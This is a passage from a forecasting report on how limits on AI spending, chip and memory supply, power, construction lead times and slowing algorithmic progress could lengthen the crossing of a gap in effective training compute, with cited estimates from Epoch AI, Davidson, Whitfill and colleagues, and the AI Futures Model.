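| Davidson's takeoff model | Spending on the largest run cannot exceed 1% of world GDP | 1%, or $1.2 trillion | 1,200 times the largest known run |
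| GATE | Investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal | 21% | 25 times total AI investment |

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model limit the cost of one training run. To compare these limits with the historical record, we can estimate how much the whole AI industry would have to spend under each. Davidson guessed that one run can use about a tenth of the world's computing in a year. On that assumption, the $200 billion run in Bio Anchors would need an industry that spends about $2 trillion a year, or 1.7% of world GDP. Davidson's $1.2 trillion run would need one that spends $12 trillion a year, or a tenth of world GDP. An ordinary technology boom could therefore support roughly the Bio Anchors limit, but Davidson's would take a much larger boom unless a single run used far more than a tenth of the world's computing.

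These ceilings also limit how long spending can keep growing quickly. If the cost of the largest training run resumed its earlier 3.5-fold annual growth, it would reach the Bio Anchors ceiling of $200 billion after 4.2 years and Davidson's ceiling of $1.2 trillion after 5.7. Crossing a 4-OOM gap takes 3.4 years at the measured rates, so the crossing would have to begin within about ten months to finish before spending reached the Bio Anchors ceiling, or within a little over two years for Davidson's. A pause in the growth of training runs would extend both deadlines, because spending would reach the ceilings later.

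GATE, an economic model built by Epoch AI, calculates the level of investment that would be best for the economy as a whole, given what automation would be worth. It takes its compute requirement from the same approach as Bio Anchors, and with its median settings it dates full automation to 2034. The $25 trillion it arrives at is nearly as much as the world now invests each year in everything, including houses and roads, and Epoch AI itself called this result dubious. The figure is a sign of how valuable full automation would be, but it is of little use for estimating how much money investors would provide, or how many chips that money could buy at short notice.

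### Could partial automation raise the ceiling?

All of these limits would change if AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson values AI at that level at $10 trillion a year. Workers earn about half of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. He thinks this is a little high, because many jobs also include physical work. If the value of AI rises this much partway through the crossing, spending could start climbing again, and the end of the ramp would matter less.

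A larger economy would raise AI spending only slightly by itself. An extra $10 trillion would raise world output by about a tenth, so AI investment at a fixed share of GDP would also rise by a tenth, or 0.04 OOMs. Spending would rise much more only if AI took a larger share of GDP, which depends on how much of the $10 trillion AI suppliers can collect. Competition between developers would lower prices and leave much of it with customers.

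With the same depreciation and return rates as before, each dollar of AI revenue can support about 70 cents of steady yearly investment. This is an overestimate because it ignores running costs.

| Share of the $10 trillion that AI suppliers collect | Revenue | Investment it can support | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | ×0.7 |
| 30% | $3 trillion | $2.1 trillion | ×2.1 |
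| 100% | $10 trillion | $7.1 trillion | ×7.1 |

If suppliers collected only a tenth of the value, automating a fifth of cognitive work would not quite justify what companies already invest. It could support seven times today's investment only if suppliers collected all of the value. But the value keeps rising as AI automates more work, towards roughly $50 trillion a year if AI could do everything, and investors who expect that rise would fund more than current revenue supports.

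The extra money also has to become usable compute in time. Revenue can grow soon after capability improves, as Anthropic's twelvefold growth shows, although many organisations will take years to change how they work. Raising money takes months, as when Alphabet raised $41 billion in a single quarter. Building the factories, power supply and data centres takes longer. One to three years seems a reasonable range for the time from new capability to new compute.

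The table shows how many years a crossing takes if it begins after spending has stopped growing. At first, effective compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year, only through better algorithms and cheaper hardware. After a delay, AI's success causes spending to grow again by 77% a year, which adds 0.25 OOMs a year to effective compute growth until spending has risen tenfold.

| Without the new ramp | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 2 years | Delay of 3 years |
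|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A one-year crossing ends before any new chips arrive, so only existing chips can speed it up. High revenue would still help developers outbid other users for those chips. In a three-year crossing, the benefit of higher spending depends almost entirely on how soon new chips arrive. In a ten-year crossing, that delay hardly matters because there is enough time to use the whole tenfold increase, so the benefit depends on how high spending can go.

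In Davidson's best-guess simulation, AI speeds up its own development in several ways, one of which is higher spending, and together they shorten the crossing from about 12 years to about 5. The model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use, so its spending probably responds to AI progress too quickly.

Investors can shorten the delay by paying for capacity before the revenue arrives, and in 2026 they were doing this on a large scale. But this uses up part of the possible rise in spending before the crossing starts, and it depends on investors staying confident. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, if AI's productivity does not jump again after the present boom, the AI industry's investment settles at about $440 billion a year, less than half of what they estimate the five companies will spend in 2027. With two more jumps by 2030, it settles at about $3.2 trillion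 a year. If AI takes much longer than expected to automate a fifth of cognitive work, spending might therefore be well below today's level when the crossing starts, and would have to return to that level before it could rise further.

A new spending ramp reduces the effect of the compute requirement but does not eliminate it. If the new ramp starts two years into a late 4-OOM crossing, the crossing would take about 5.0 years instead of 6.2, which closes roughly 40% of the difference from a crossing within the original ramp. If it starts after one year, it would close about half of the difference.

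## When will chip supply, power and construction times slow compute growth?

A developer with unlimited money would still have to wait for suppliers to make chips, build data centres and connect them to electricity. In 2026 the scarcest input was memory for AI chips, and that shortage will probably last through 2027. After that, the limit is likely to be the supply of advanced processors and, around 2030, the machines that print them. Electricity has delayed individual sites more than it has slowed the growth of the world's total compute, but it could become a serious limit by the end of the decade.

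### Making the chips

Making an AI chip takes three main steps. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic, onto silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

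According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became scarcer as TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These companies can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but they have almost nobody left to outbid for packaging and memory, where supply can grow only as fast as new production lines open.

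Packaging is catching up with demand. The research firm TrendForce expects TSMC to package 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would cut the shortfall from about 20% to 10% over the year, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said supply was still "extremely tight" in July (quoted in Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Nvidia has reserved about half of the year's output, roughly 650,000 wafers, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

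Memory supply is harder to expand quickly enough, partly because each new chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Some of that extra memory would have gone to China if American export controls had not stopped the sales, and the designers cannot repeat that gain. All three suppliers are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027.

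The shortage has slowed compute growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were also more powerful. Growth in the amount of AI computing power the world adds each quarter may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

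Nvidia will move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process with Rubin, so AI companies will need a larger share of that process's wafers. TSMC is expanding quickly. It planned to invest $40–42 billion in 2025 (Futu) and $52–56 billion in 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026). By July 2026 it had raised that year's figure to $60–64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion (张, *台积电法说会*).

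TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction. New 3-nanometre plants should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. But a chip factory takes two to three years to build, and supply will probably stay tight for about three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Most of the advanced wafers available before 2029 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are under construction. If AI suddenly became much more valuable in 2027, developers could buy wafers from other customers but could not get a new factory running before 2029 or 2030. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and reach high volume.

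### How far logic supply could stretch

Outbidding other customers works like the headroom in the toy model, because it lets AI chip production grow faster than total wafer supply until AI's share of wafers stops rising. Suppose AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per wafer improves by 49% a year, the same as performance per dollar, AI will need about 1.7 times as many wafers each year as the year before. Total wafer supply might grow by 20–30% a year, in which case AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to half in about 2030. If the share then stopped rising, AI compute would grow only 1.8- or 1.9-fold a year.

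That is a fall from 0.40 orders of magnitude a year to between 0.25 and 0.29. The fall could come sooner, because the best AI chips use only the newest processes. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks's notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, reports that Nvidia has secured over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027.

TSMC's guidance implies little slowdown before 2029. In January it expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by an average of 55–60% a year from 2024 to 2029. With the same hardware gains, computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year. In July TSMC said demand was stronger than it had expected in January but gave no new number, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Some of the revenue growth could come from higher prices, though, and Morningstar expects TSMC to raise prices in 2027.

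Wafer supply depends in turn on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028. In July, TSMC saw no bottleneck to its expansion. By October it called equipment supply tight, although it had ordered early and kept its investment plans unchanged.

### Power and construction

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which is comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year). The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so computing power per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

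If that improvement continues, the world's AI computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while its electrical capacity grows about 1.8-fold. Electrical capacity would then reach about 95 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 300 gigawatts at the end of 2029, or 60% of the roughly 500 gigawatts the United States uses on average. The industry might reach 95 gigawatts with gas turbines and power plants already on order, but 300 gigawatts would require a huge expansion of the electricity supply.

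The same calculation gives a rough date for the lithography limit. Patel estimated that about 700 of ASML's most advanced machines will exist by 2030, and that 3.5 of them can support one gigawatt of AI chips. In theory, the machines could therefore support at most 200 gigawatts, if they made only AI chips. At a growth rate of 1.8-fold a year, total AI power capacity would pass 200 gigawatts in 2029, and the amount added each year would pass it in 2030. Patel assumed that ASML would increase production from about 70 machines a year to about 100 by 2030. If the increases of 30% apply to these machines, ASML could pass 100 in 2028.

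In the near term, chips look scarcer than power. TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the company's wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, and that large cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC later sent teams to inspect American data centres and reported that construction and power supply were on schedule. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that customers can use its chips, but it would also lose money if it built factories for chips that customers didn't have the power to run.

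Local power shortages are still common. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI used mobile generators when it built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, because the local grid could not supply enough power. Such workarounds cost more but save time.

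Construction has also been faster than forecasters expected. Large data centres now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. xAI's Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October. Epoch AI estimates such dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. An individual date could therefore be wrong by several months.

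The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine-month doubling that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for the performance of leading systems between 2019 and 2025. This trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates to reflect their uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. Epoch AI expects the record to fall behind the trend for a while, then catch up around the end of 2027, when two much larger sites open.

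### The lead-time argument

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even without a hard physical limit. Developers expand in steps because they do not know how much a larger system will earn. Each larger step requires slower construction, so investors wait longer to see whether the previous step paid off. Their table gives the lead time for each kind of expansion.

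| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

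From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. Edelman and Ho thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

A delay of one year per tenfold increase can produce this result because the delays accumulate, even though a trillion dollars is only 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 OOMs. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds, multiplying its compute by 2.2 each time, and investors wait for the results of one round before they pay for the next. The first round takes a year. Each round adds 0.34 OOMs of compute, so the next takes about four months longer than the one before.

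| Value of compute at the end of the round | Length of the round | Date on the old trend | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 years | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | 1.3 years | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | 1.7 years | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | 2.0 years | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | 2.4 years | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | 0.9 years (part of a round) | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

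This simple version gives a date close to Edelman and Ho's. Compute keeps growing, but by the fifth round its growth has slowed from 2.2-fold to about 1.4-fold a year.

The result is sensitive to how quickly lead times lengthen. Edelman and Ho say that a tenfold increase might plausibly add four months instead of eight, though their main estimate is about a year. In the simple version, eight months would move the trillion-dollar date to mid-2033 and four months to early 2032. Edelman and Ho also apply the argument to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer gave them a larger share of its chips.

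Long lead times slow growth only if investors wait to commit money. A developer that always orders chips three years ahead can grow as fast as one that orders a year ahead, if it orders enough. But the orders become much larger and riskier. To keep growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have to order 2.2 times its current capacity with a one-year lead time, 11 times with a three-year lead time and 52 times with a five-year lead time. Few investors would pay for a 52-fold expansion based on a forecast.

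Edelman and Ho suggest several ways around the problem. Better benchmarks might show what a model is worth before customers have used it. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. AI and robots might eventually speed up construction. Companies can also build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

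Events since then have mostly gone against the forecast. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, its power capacity will have grown more than sixfold in two years. Over the same period, the value of its compute would have grown about 4.8-fold under the old trend and about 3.5-fold under the lead-time forecast. Developers have also signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars without waiting to see what the last expansion earned.

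However, the argument has not yet been tested against the longest delays, which come when growth depends on new chip factories. That may not happen until around 2030. So far, developers have grown by building data centres and taking a larger share of existing chip production, both of which take two years or less. OpenAI's plan for 2027 is also only a forecast, from a company that was struggling to raise money in late 2026.

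### Projected compute paths

Several forecasts of AI progress project how fast compute will grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. It assumes FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace. Thomas Kwa's projection in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is based on Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and roughly follows the AI Futures Model after 2030.

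| Projection | What grows | Growth before | When it slows | Growth after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Largest training runs | 4–5× a year | Not before 2030 | Not projected | Investor sentiment, regulation or shortages could end the trend early |
| Edelman and Ho | A developer's total compute | 2.2× a year | Gradually, from 2025 | About 1.4× a year by the early 2030s | Longer lead times |
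| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's research compute | About 3.3× a year | About 2028 | Slower, then constant after 2030 | OpenAI's spending forecasts |
| METR (Kwa) | Compute for AI development | 2.6× a year | 2030 | 2× a year, falling to 1.25× by 2058 | Chosen to match the AI Futures Model |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | A leading developer's compute | – | Around 2030 | Close to Kwa's path | Limits on chips, investment, hiring and energy |

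None of these projections shows compute growth stopping abruptly. In Edelman and Ho's projection, growth slows a little more with each round. In Kwa's, it drops from 2.6-fold to 2-fold a year in 2030, then falls gradually to about 1.7-fold a year in 2040.

The projection in *AI in 2030* would eventually lead to a sharper slowdown in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI expected training runs to grow 4–5-fold a year and the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold. Runs could grow faster than capacity because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's capacity while under way. With runs growing 4.5-fold a year, that share would almost double annually and reach 30% in a little under four years, around mid-2029. If developers could not go beyond 30%, growth in training compute would then fall from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year, even if chip supply kept growing as before.

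Parts of that projection are already out of date. Training compute is well behind it, because the largest known training run has not grown since July 2025. Total computing capacity is ahead of it, having roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI now puts its growth at 2.6-fold a year. *AI in 2030* also projected that AI data centres would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030. That is about 42 gigawatts, since world electricity use averages about 3,500 gigawatts, and AI data centres could reach it in 2026 or 2027.

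Edelman and Ho's path has also underestimated compute growth so far. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI forecasts from 2025, and OpenAI has since raised its expected cash burn for 2026 by about 80%. Its compute is therefore probably growing faster in the near term than those forecasts implied, but its funding difficulties also make a slowdown before 2028 more plausible. Kwa's 2.6-fold rate still matches the growth in world capacity, although OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster by taking a larger share of that capacity.

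A modest slowdown may already be under way. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. But the amount added each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Even if additions keep growing at that rate, the total's growth will slow toward 2.5-fold a year, from 0.52 to 0.40 OOMs a year, as recent additions make up more of the total.

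If compute growth slows gradually, a higher compute requirement lengthens the crossing only moderately. Suppose training runs follow Kwa's path and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. A 4-OOM crossing then takes about 4.7 years if it starts at the beginning of 2027, 5.2 if it starts in 2030, and 5.7 if it starts in 2040. If training compute stopped growing, the crossing would take 8.4 years.

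## Does algorithmic progress slow down when compute growth does?

Those crossing times assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year no matter how slowly compute grows. But researchers find better methods partly by training models and comparing the results, which takes chips. If the end of the spending ramp slows the growth of compute for experiments, algorithmic progress may slow too.

Suppose physical compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, 0.4 from higher spending and 0.2 from better hardware, and algorithmic progress adds another 0.5. Effective compute then grows by 1.1 OOMs a year. When spending levels off, physical compute grows by only 0.2 OOMs a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, effective compute still grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, and a crossing takes about 1.6 times as long. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to a third of its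 old pace, or about 0.17 OOMs a year. Effective compute then grows by about 0.37 OOMs a year, and the crossing takes three times as long.

The table gives the years needed to cross a 4-OOM gap in this example and at the measured growth rates. The last row uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year.

| Growth from spending, hardware and algorithms (OOMs a year) | Spending keeps climbing | Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | Flat spending, algorithms slow in proportion |
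|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 (example) | 3.6 | 5.7 (×1.6) | 10.9 (×3.0) |
| 0.54, 0.17 and 0.48 (measured) | 3.4 | 6.2 (×1.8) | 14.0 (×4.2) |
| 0.54, 0.17 and 0.78 (measured, sixfold algorithms) | 2.7 | 4.2 (×1.6) | 11.2 (×4.2) |

Faster algorithmic progress reduces the slowdown from flat spending only if that progress doesn't depend on compute. If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, effective compute growth slows by the same factor as compute growth, however fast algorithms were improving before. At the measured rates, that factor is 4.2 (0.71 ÷ 0.17).

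Spending growth will probably slow before it stops, and whether algorithmic progress slows with compute growth matters during that period too. If it slowed in proportion, crossing 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute on Kwa's projected path would take about 5 years starting in 2027 and 9 to 10 years starting in 2040. The later crossing would take nearly twice as long as the earlier one, compared with about a fifth longer if algorithmic progress didn't slow.

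### A model in which capability follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues derive the proportional case from a simple model. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times the training compute C:

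Y = F(A × C)

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments. If E is the compute that a developer spends on them, then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find. Economists use an equation of the same form for research in general, where good ideas usually become scarcer as people find them.

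For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same pace. That happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If experiments grow more slowly than this balance requires, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, and algorithmic progress slows until both grow at the same rate again.

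Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of research compute, E and C grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε has been constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. They estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89, which fits their chart of OpenAI's history, where compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

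These equations have no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit progress, so more or better researchers would make no difference without more compute. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They call the assumption contestable and say their forecasts hold only while it is roughly true.

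The slowdown would also take time. If β is 1 and experiments stop growing when algorithms are improving threefold a year, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves in about 11 months but takes ten years to fall to a twelfth of its initial value. With this delay, the crossing that the table puts at 14 years would take about 12.

### Testing the proportional model

If ε is constant, models that use the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes in much the same way. Whitfill and colleagues measured Llama's time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on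 other benchmarks.

A single slope, fitted to all 30 data points with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained about 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between models. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

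The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it tests only the link from training compute to capability. The dispute is about the link from experiments to better algorithms, which can't be tested by comparing models that share their algorithms. The historical record doesn't settle the dispute either, because compute and research staff grew while algorithms improved for more than a decade. The record would look the same if algorithms had improved for reasons that had little to do with compute.

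In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one third. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, even though the smaller weight on compute seems to contradict their main assumption. The result changes little because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so most of the growth in its research inputs still came from compute. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that the same investment pays for researchers and compute, so hiring would probably slow when compute spending did.

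Applying those weights to the measured rates gives a result between the two extremes in the table. If spending on compute stops growing but staff still grow 1.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25 OOMs a year. A 4-OOM crossing then takes 9.6 years, 2.8 times as long as before. But ten years of hiring at that pace would give a developer over 100 times as many staff, which is hard to imagine on a flat compute budget. So a crossing that long would probably be closer to the proportional case.

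Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029, the date if compute stays on its old trend. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

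The delays are longer if training compute has diminishing returns, and the slightly weaker results of the largest models may be a sign that it does. A curved fit raises R² to 0.972. When Whitfill and colleagues used this fit in their forecast, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

Time horizons have since grown much faster than either forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. This raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to tenfold. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the old pace, the horizon of about an hour in March 2025 would have reached only seven hours by November 2026.

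From a time horizon of 27 hours, AI would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 at the new pace and in mid-2028 at the old one. The exact date depends on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those estimates could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about four months at the new pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

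The faster trend shows that capability can speed up without a matching increase in compute growth. For the proportional rule to explain tenfold growth in time horizons, research compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year too, but OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold. Compute was still growing quickly, though, so the trend doesn't show that a compute slowdown would be harmless.

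Whitfill and colleagues used the same equations to estimate algorithmic progress. They divided the growth of the time horizon by ε to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of training compute. This gave about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Applying the same method to the November trend, with training compute growing fivefold a year, gives algorithmic progress of about 30-fold a year. It seems more likely that ε has changed than that algorithms are improving this fast. Developers have moved a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, which may raise performance on long software tasks more than the same compute in pretraining would. That shift can't continue once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute, so some of the recent speed may be temporary.

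### A tenfold cut in research compute

In November 2026, forecasters behind the AI Futures Model estimated that if a developer lost 90% of its research compute, takeoff would take about six times as long (median, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times). They assumed the cut would apply equally to experiments, the chips that run AI researchers, and the training of finished models.

They treat training as a continuous process that adds to a stock of effective compute. The speed of progress at any moment is

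(training FLOP per year × algorithmic efficiency) ÷ effective compute so far

A tenfold cut in training compute immediately makes progress ten times slower. The developer keeps its existing model and continues to find better algorithms, but more slowly because it can run fewer experiments. Better algorithms make each new FLOP more valuable, so progress recovers part of its speed and eventually settles at this slower rate of algorithmic improvement.

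The size of the lasting slowdown, N, follows from comparing the developer with an otherwise identical one that kept all its compute, when both have reached the same capability. The smaller developer has a tenth of the compute and progresses N times more slowly. According to the formula for speed, its algorithms must then be 10 ÷ N times as efficient. But better algorithms are harder to improve, by a factor of (10 ÷ N)^β. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of k, the two effects multiply:

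N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β

For example, suppose the cut reduces research effort fourfold and β is 1. Then N² = 40, so progress is about 6.3 times slower. If improvements did not get harder to find, N would be 4. If they got harder extremely quickly, N would approach 10, because the developer could make up for almost none of the lost compute.

In simulations with the AI Futures Model, cutting a developer to a tenth of its chips slowed progress by a median factor of 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI was at the time. A cut two years before AI could do all of a developer's coding would slow progress about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty is about the current rate of algorithmic progress. The forecasters polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly research depends on experiment compute, so the sixfold figure is partly based on expert opinion. It may also be too low, since real developers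 sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips.

The figure of six cannot replace the multipliers in the earlier table, because it comes from comparing two developers whose compute has stopped growing, one with a tenth as much as the other. When the spending ramp ends, a developer keeps its chips, but its compute grows more slowly. If growth falls from 0.71 to 0.17 OOMs a year, then after about 1.9 years the developer has a tenth of the compute it would have had on the old trend, and after 3.7 years it has a hundredth. A crossing that takes a year would be almost over before the shortfall mattered.

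If compute were cut once and then grew at its old rate of 0.71 OOMs a year, the developer would regain its lost compute in 1.4 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, algorithmic progress would also return to its old rate, so the cut would cause a delay but no permanent slowdown. If compute growth slowed instead, the loss would be small at first but increase every year.

Still, the estimate gives a sense of how strongly progress depends on compute. If the relation is equally strong at every scale, a sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute means that halving compute slows progress by a factor of about 1.7, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 1.9.

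### Progress without larger training runs

Anthropic's recent models seem to be evidence against such a slowdown. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and most of the company's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, although some were the most capable in the world at release. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

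OpenAI's published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, fit this account up to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

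So algorithms can improve quickly while the largest training runs stay about the same size, but that doesn't show they can do so when research compute stays the same. Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that stops enlarging its final training runs has more chips left for experiments, but it loses that option when its spending stops growing.

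The effect on research would then depend on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, their total compute determines how many ideas they can test. That number grew severalfold each year while compute was growing, and it would stop growing under flat budgets. But if an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest model, the growth in compute gave researchers larger experiments rather than more of them, and algorithms improved anyway. Once training runs stopped growing, experiments would stop getting more expensive, and a flat budget would pay for as many as before.

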